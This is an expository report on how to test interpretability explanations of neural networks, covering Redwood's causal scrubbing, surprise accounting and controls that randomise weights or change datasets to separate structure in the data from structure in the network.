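In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers. The explanation is that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D checks whether either check succeeded. The third number and part C play no role. If this is right, two kinds of swap should be harmless:

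- Replace A's activation with its activation on another input for which the check has the same result. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) qualify, since the first number exceeds 3 in both.
- Replace anything that should be irrelevant, such as C's activation, with its value on a random input from the dataset.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every permitted swap at once, so a single output can combine activations from many inputs. The score is 100% if the loss stays at the network's normal level, and 0% if it rises to the network's loss with shuffled labels.

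Redwood tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The first claim recovered 88% of the model's performance when combined with one of the other two, and 84% when combined with the other. All three together recovered only 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps. In the full test, up to 51 inputs contributed to one output.

The other test concerned induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The usual explanation recovered 35% of the performance. A revised version, which among other changes also let the model compare groups of three tokens, recovered 86%. Redwood had selected web passages where induction was likely to help, so the scores apply to such passages and not to web text in general.

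Redwood prefers swapping activations to setting them to zero or their average, because zeros and averages can push the network into states it never normally reaches. A swapped activation still has a realistic value, but the value no longer carries information about the current input.

Swapping can also make a bad explanation look good. Suppose two parts of a network always make the same random error, with a variance of 1. The sum of the two errors then has a variance of 4. If the test takes the two errors from different inputs, the variance falls to 2, so the altered network may perform better than the original. An explanation that overlooks the link between the errors would therefore score better than it should.

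Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote in the comments that he still considered the score by far the most reasonable one available. But he thought the work's main contribution was its negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field a few months later. He now thinks researchers should judge their methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commenter had used the test on networks trained on modular arithmetic and found that the existing explanations held up quite well.

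### Where the replacements come from

The score depends on which inputs supply the replacement activations. In an example invented for this report, a classifier has to tell trams from buses. Half the photographs show trams under overhead wires, and the other half show buses with no wires above them. The classifier uses only the wires and is right every time.

Suppose someone proposes the false explanation that the classifier uses only the vehicle, not the sky. The test would replace everything the network computes from the sky with the corresponding values from another photograph.

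| Source of the replacement sky | Accuracy after the swap | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Any photograph | 50% | 0% |
| A photograph of the same kind of vehicle | 100% | 100% |

Redwood's algorithm would use any photograph in the dataset, and would therefore reject the explanation. But it can only reject the explanation by putting buses under tram wires, which never happens in D. On D, a classifier that looks at vehicles gives the same answers as one that looks at wires.

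If someone proposed only that the classifier's final score represents the kind of vehicle, causal scrubbing would swap scores between photographs of the same kind. Vehicles of the same kind all get the same score, so this vaguer explanation would recover 100% of the performance. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset.

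A dataset may also lack the inputs that a test needs. Redwood's example is a text with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text on the web fits, so there is nothing to swap it with. Redwood notes that another way of producing matching samples would solve this, and a conditional generator could be one. But a generator trained on the tram photographs might have the same gap as the data and never produce a bus under wires.

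Causal scrubbing is one of about ten methods that Geiger (2025) unifies under a mathematical theory called causal abstraction. Like causal scrubbing, some of the others, such as activation patching, insert activations from one input into the network's run on another, so their results depend on the choice of inputs.

### What each standard charges for describing the data

Uniform inputs have a very short description. For example, "784 fair coin tosses" is enough for random black-and-white images of MNIST's size. The description of natural inputs can be long, and the three standards treat its length differently. Causal scrubbing doesn't count it, because the replacements come from the dataset and the explanation doesn't have to describe any regularity in them. Compact proofs take the input distribution D as given. Surprise accounting could count the length, but ARC's definition doesn't specify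 how.

Suppose the tram classifier labels 1,000 photographs correctly. Without an explanation, each correct label is as surprising as the result of a coin toss, so the total surprise is 1,000 bits. If the classifier could have relied on any one of 16 features, such as wires, rails or the vehicle itself, naming the wires takes only log2 16 = 4 bits.

"It answers 'tram' when it sees wires" completely and correctly describes the classifier. But surprise accounting treats wires and trams as unrelated by default, so each label would still be right only half the time. The total is 1,004 bits, which is worse than no explanation. The missing fact is that wires and trams always occur together, and the total depends on how many bits it takes to state that fact.

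| Treatment of the fact about the data | Naming the feature | The fact about the data | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 4 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,004 |
| Free | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One parameter fitted to 1,000 examples | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| One coincidence per photograph | 4 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,004 |

The 5 bits in the third row are ½ log2 1,000, the penalty under the Bayesian information criterion. The last row treats the match between wires and vehicle in each photograph as a separate coincidence. ARC describes an explanation's surprise in two ways, as free parameters or as the number of times it worked out for no apparent reason. Both give 23 bits for the circuit, but here they could give 5 bits or 1,000.

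The explanation of a classifier that recognises the vehicle itself also takes 4 bits to name the feature, but it doesn't rely on any fact about the data. If such facts aren't counted, both classifiers score 4 bits, and the score doesn't show that one of them will fail on a bus parked under tram wires. If the fact is counted at 5 bits, the total is 9 bits for the classifier that relies on it and 4 for the one that doesn't. The extra 5 bits represent the part of the explanation that someone has to check again whenever the photographs change.

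A proof that the classifier is 100% accurate on D would also rely on a hidden premise, that the two unusual combinations of vehicle and wires never occur in D. The proof needs this premise because the classifier is right only half the time when all four combinations are weighted equally. Examples can't prove the premise, but they can support a statistical claim. If neither unusual combination appears in 1,000 random photographs from D, we can say with 95% confidence that the two together make up at most 0.3% of D, and therefore that accuracy is at least 99.7%.

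In this example, the fact about the data takes only slightly more bits than the network, but the gap can easily become much larger. If the explanation had to include the correlation between every pair of the 16 features, the 120 correlations would take 600 bits at 5 bits each, compared with 4 for the network. A trained generator can also be far larger than the classifier, as Flux-dev is compared with ResNet-50.

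Adding the two measures together would make almost any explanation of a small image classifier look bad, while leaving out the data would make the tram classifier look as well explained as one that recognises trams. It seems better to report the two measures separately. Researchers also need to describe a set of photographs only once, even if they run 100 classifiers on it.

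## Telling structure in the data from structure in the network

Facts about the data are easy to separate from facts about the network in an invented example such as the tram classifier. This is hard in a real network because structured inputs produce structured activations almost regardless of the weights. An explanation can therefore score well by describing only the inputs.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list telling structure in the data from structure in the network as an open problem. They add that apparent structure may also come from the minds of the researchers looking for it. Several groups have tried to separate these sources by changing either the network or the data while keeping the other fixed.

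### Networks that have learned nothing

One control is to replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the analysis. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some heat maps still looked plausible after this change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for many other methods. Its title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had not corrected for the number of places they checked.

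Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent represents one concept. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input.

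| Version | Weights after the input | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones | Trained |
| Randomised throughout | Random, as above | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Before training | Pythia's own starting weights | Pythia's own starting embeddings |
| Noise control | Trained | New Gaussian noise every time a token occurs |

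For each of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, a language model read passages that activated the latent and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the latent.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained network and the three random ones overlapped when the inputs were regular. The noise control, which has trained weights but irregular inputs, scored close to chance. The score therefore seems to have depended mostly on the inputs, though the random networks did less well at the smallest size.

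The latents themselves differed between trained and random networks. In one random network, a latent responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In a network before training, another responded to "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. The activity of such latents is easy to predict but involves no understanding of the text. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in the later layers of trained networks but not in those of random ones. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

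A short calculation shows how random weights can preserve structure. Suppose the activations entering a layer are x = Az, where A is a fixed matrix and z is a long list of mostly zeros, such as a record of which concepts are present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WA)z.

Multiplying the data Az by a weight matrix W gives WAz, which still contains the same sparse z, so an autoencoder may be able to recover it. A ReLU makes this argument less exact, but in small experiments random two-layer networks seemed to preserve sparse structure and sometimes to add more. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added structure explains the results for Pythia.

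### Later tests with random baselines

Random networks don't always do this well. Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on single-layer transformers and one on chess, in which trained networks did clearly better. They suggest that chess is different because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything sparse in the input. By contrast, a word in a text is already a separate item before any network processes it.

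*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, without training an autoencoder. It scores detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Random weights | Trained weights | Share of the trained model's lead over chance that random weights reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 36% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 39% |
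| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 52% |

This test does distinguish trained networks from random ones, but random networks still achieve a third to a half of the trained networks' lead over chance. The paper attributes this to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers. An unsupervised search of 200 candidates in each random model returned only one feature, which grouped "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo" with other unrelated tokens.

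The comparison used one random network per model, so it can't show how much random networks vary. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the smallest p-value a test with B random networks can give is 1/(B + 1). That is 0.5 with one network and just below 0.05 with 20.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, to test whether the autoencoder's own learning matters. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. For detecting a given concept with a single latent, the partly random ones scored 0.69 against 0.72. On a test that edits one fact and checks that others stay the same, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

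The closest matches came from a version that let each latent's direction in activation space turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning therefore helps, but autoencoders that have learned little can still score well on the usual measures.

The same study also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can thus reproduce most of the variance by capturing what is frequent in the data. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

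Finding a feature more strongly in a trained network than in a random one also doesn't show that the feature is useful. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to a single class, which once looked like a promising way to understand image classifiers. Later work found that these neurons harmed performance, and then traced them to an early stage of training, which had produced them without any benefit to the finished network.

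### One neuron on four collections of text

The opposite control keeps the network and changes the data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used four collections of sentences to study Google's language model BERT. For each neuron in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with dates, and in novels, to sentences about people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who used only one collection would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have depended on the collection.

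To find out how common this was, two people looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which combine all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a particular neuron is special. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

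Geometry explains much of this. BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and sentences with similar content get similar lists. If a and b are two such lists and v is any direction of length 1, then

|v·a − v·b| ≤ ‖a − b‖.

Sentences that are close together in the representation space have similar values along every direction. When sentences are ranked by their value along a direction, the neighbours of the top sentence therefore tend to rank high too, and people mistake their shared subject for the meaning of the direction. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the top-ranked sentences change with the collection.

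A narrow dataset can also make an incomplete explanation look perfect. Suppose a neuron's value is q + d, where q is 1 if the sentence contains a quoted title, d is 1 if it begins with a date, and each is 0 otherwise. In a collection of questions where none begins with a date, "the neuron detects quoted titles" is right every time. So is "the neuron detects dates" in an encyclopedia with no quoted titles. More sentences of the same kind would not correct either explanation.

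Some meanings hold more widely. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency steadily rose or fell from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still more than the roughly 0.5% expected if the collections had nothing in common. BERT therefore seems to have a few general directions among many that apply to only one kind of text.

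### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. If the simplified copy makes the same predictions, they study the copy. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such copies still agree with the original on new kinds of input.

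One study trained small transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this in its second layer, where each position compares itself with the earlier ones and takes information from those that match best. The study simplified this comparison in several ways. One copy of the network kept only four dimensions of the vectors being compared, and another let each position take information only from its best match.

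| Test strings | Original network's accuracy | Copy with four dimensions | Copy with a single match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements of brackets | 100% | Almost always agrees | Agrees closely |
| New arrangements | Nearly 100% | Often disagrees | Agrees closely |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Often disagrees | Slightly more accurate than the original |

The copy with four dimensions understates how well the network handles new strings, and the other copy overstates it. A test on familiar strings would not have revealed either error.

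Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers that they trained on Java code. They simplified one part of the network at a time and measured how often the simplified network matched the original's correct predictions of the next character. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a part that helps copy names from earlier in the code. When the next character belonged to a repeated name, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

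These copies can fail because the directions with the most variation are not always the ones that determine the network's answer. Suppose one number in a layer is +3 or −3, a second is +1 or −1, and the two have the same sign on 99% of inputs from D. The network's answer is the sign of the second number. The direction in which the pair varies most accounts for 99.6% of the variance, but a point's position along it always has the same sign as the first number. A copy that keeps only this direction agrees with the network on 99% of inputs from D, but only half of the time on inputs where the two signs are unrelated.

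*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that, in a small network, keeping two directions was enough to identify an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

The same risk applies to the advice that ARC wants to supply to its estimators. A list of the cumulants that matter on D could give an accurate average for D but a poor one for another distribution.

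### A procedure in three steps

Together, these controls suggest a procedure for checking an explanation on structured inputs.

| Step | Claim it tests | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data and randomise the network | The score reflects something the network has learned | The score is not evidence of learning, though the explanation may still be true |
| Keep the network and change the data | The explanation holds beyond the inputs that suggested it | The explanation describes the network on the original data and has to say so |
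| Keep the network and change one factor of a generator at a time | The factor named in the explanation affects the output | The network probably relies on something else that usually accompanies that factor |

Suppose someone can tell from the tram classifier's activations, with 95% accuracy, whether a photograph contains overhead wires. If the same method is 94% accurate when the classifier's weights are random, the result mainly shows that wires are easy to detect in the photographs, although the trained classifier may still use them.

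The choice of which weights to randomise also affects what the comparison tests. Keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything, while randomising a single block tests only that block. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, uses random networks but also compares models trained on stories with models trained on code. Both kinds are trained with the same procedure, so a difference between them should come from the content of the training data.

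In the second step, one could test the tram classifier on photographs from a city with trolleybuses, which run under wires. If the classifier relies on wires, it will classify these buses as trams. Biderman and colleagues recommend changes of this kind, which keep the proposed mechanism intact and break the shortcuts that compete with it. Changing the inputs has also helped neuroscientists, who long studied the retina with simple bars and grids. When they switched to natural scenes, they found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which the simple patterns could not have revealed.

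Photographs from another city also differ in their streets, light and vehicles. A generator can separate these factors if it takes the vehicle v and the wires w as inputs, along with noise z for everything else. The effect of the wires is then

E[f(g(v, wires, z)) − f(g(v, no wires, z))],

with the same v and z in both pictures. If f is 1 for "tram" and 0 for "bus", this effect is 1 for the tram classifier, and the effect of changing only the vehicle is 0. The original photographs can't provide either number, because in them the vehicle and the wires always change together.

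The bracket experiments show why it helps to change factors separately. The copy with a single match failed only on deeper nesting, so a mixed test set could have hidden the cause. They also show that changing only one factor is hard. The new strings with familiar arrangements all had at most 30 brackets, so Friedman and colleagues split the strings with new arrangements into short and long ones to keep length from skewing the comparison. An image generator might likewise darken the sky whenever it adds wires, and someone would have to check for that.

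Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose a classifier answers "tram" if it sees either wires or rails, and every picture of a tram has both. Removing only the wires or only the rails doesn't change the answer, so each seems irrelevant, but removing both does change it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such redundancy as common in neural networks and as a major reason why incompatible explanations can fit the same network. Testing every combination of features would solve the problem in this example, but 16 features that can each be present or absent have 65,536 combinations.

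### Why a trained network should resemble its data

Even so, an explanation of a network can reasonably resemble a description of its data, because training fits the network to the data. The matched-statistics experiments show that the network picks up more of the data's regularities as training continues. The best possible classifier for D would output the exact probability of each label given the input. Those probabilities are facts about D, so a complete account of the classifier's outputs would also describe D.

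Heap and colleagues point out that a random network that preserves the sparse structure of its input is performing a basic form of computation, which an autoencoder might describe correctly. Equal scores for trained and random networks would then mean that both descriptions are accurate, and that the score doesn't measure what training added.

A score that random networks can match is weak evidence for an explanation, but not evidence against it. Suppose explanations of learned features get a high score 90% of the time, and explanations of random networks do so 87% of the time. A high score then multiplies the odds that a feature is learned by 0.90/0.87, or about 1.03, which raises a 50% chance to about 51%.

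Likewise, an explanation that fails on new data may still be correct for the original data. "Neuron 221 responds to questions about songs" describes BERT's behaviour on Quora questions quite well and could be part of a correct explanation for that input distribution, but it is wrong about what the neuron does in novels.
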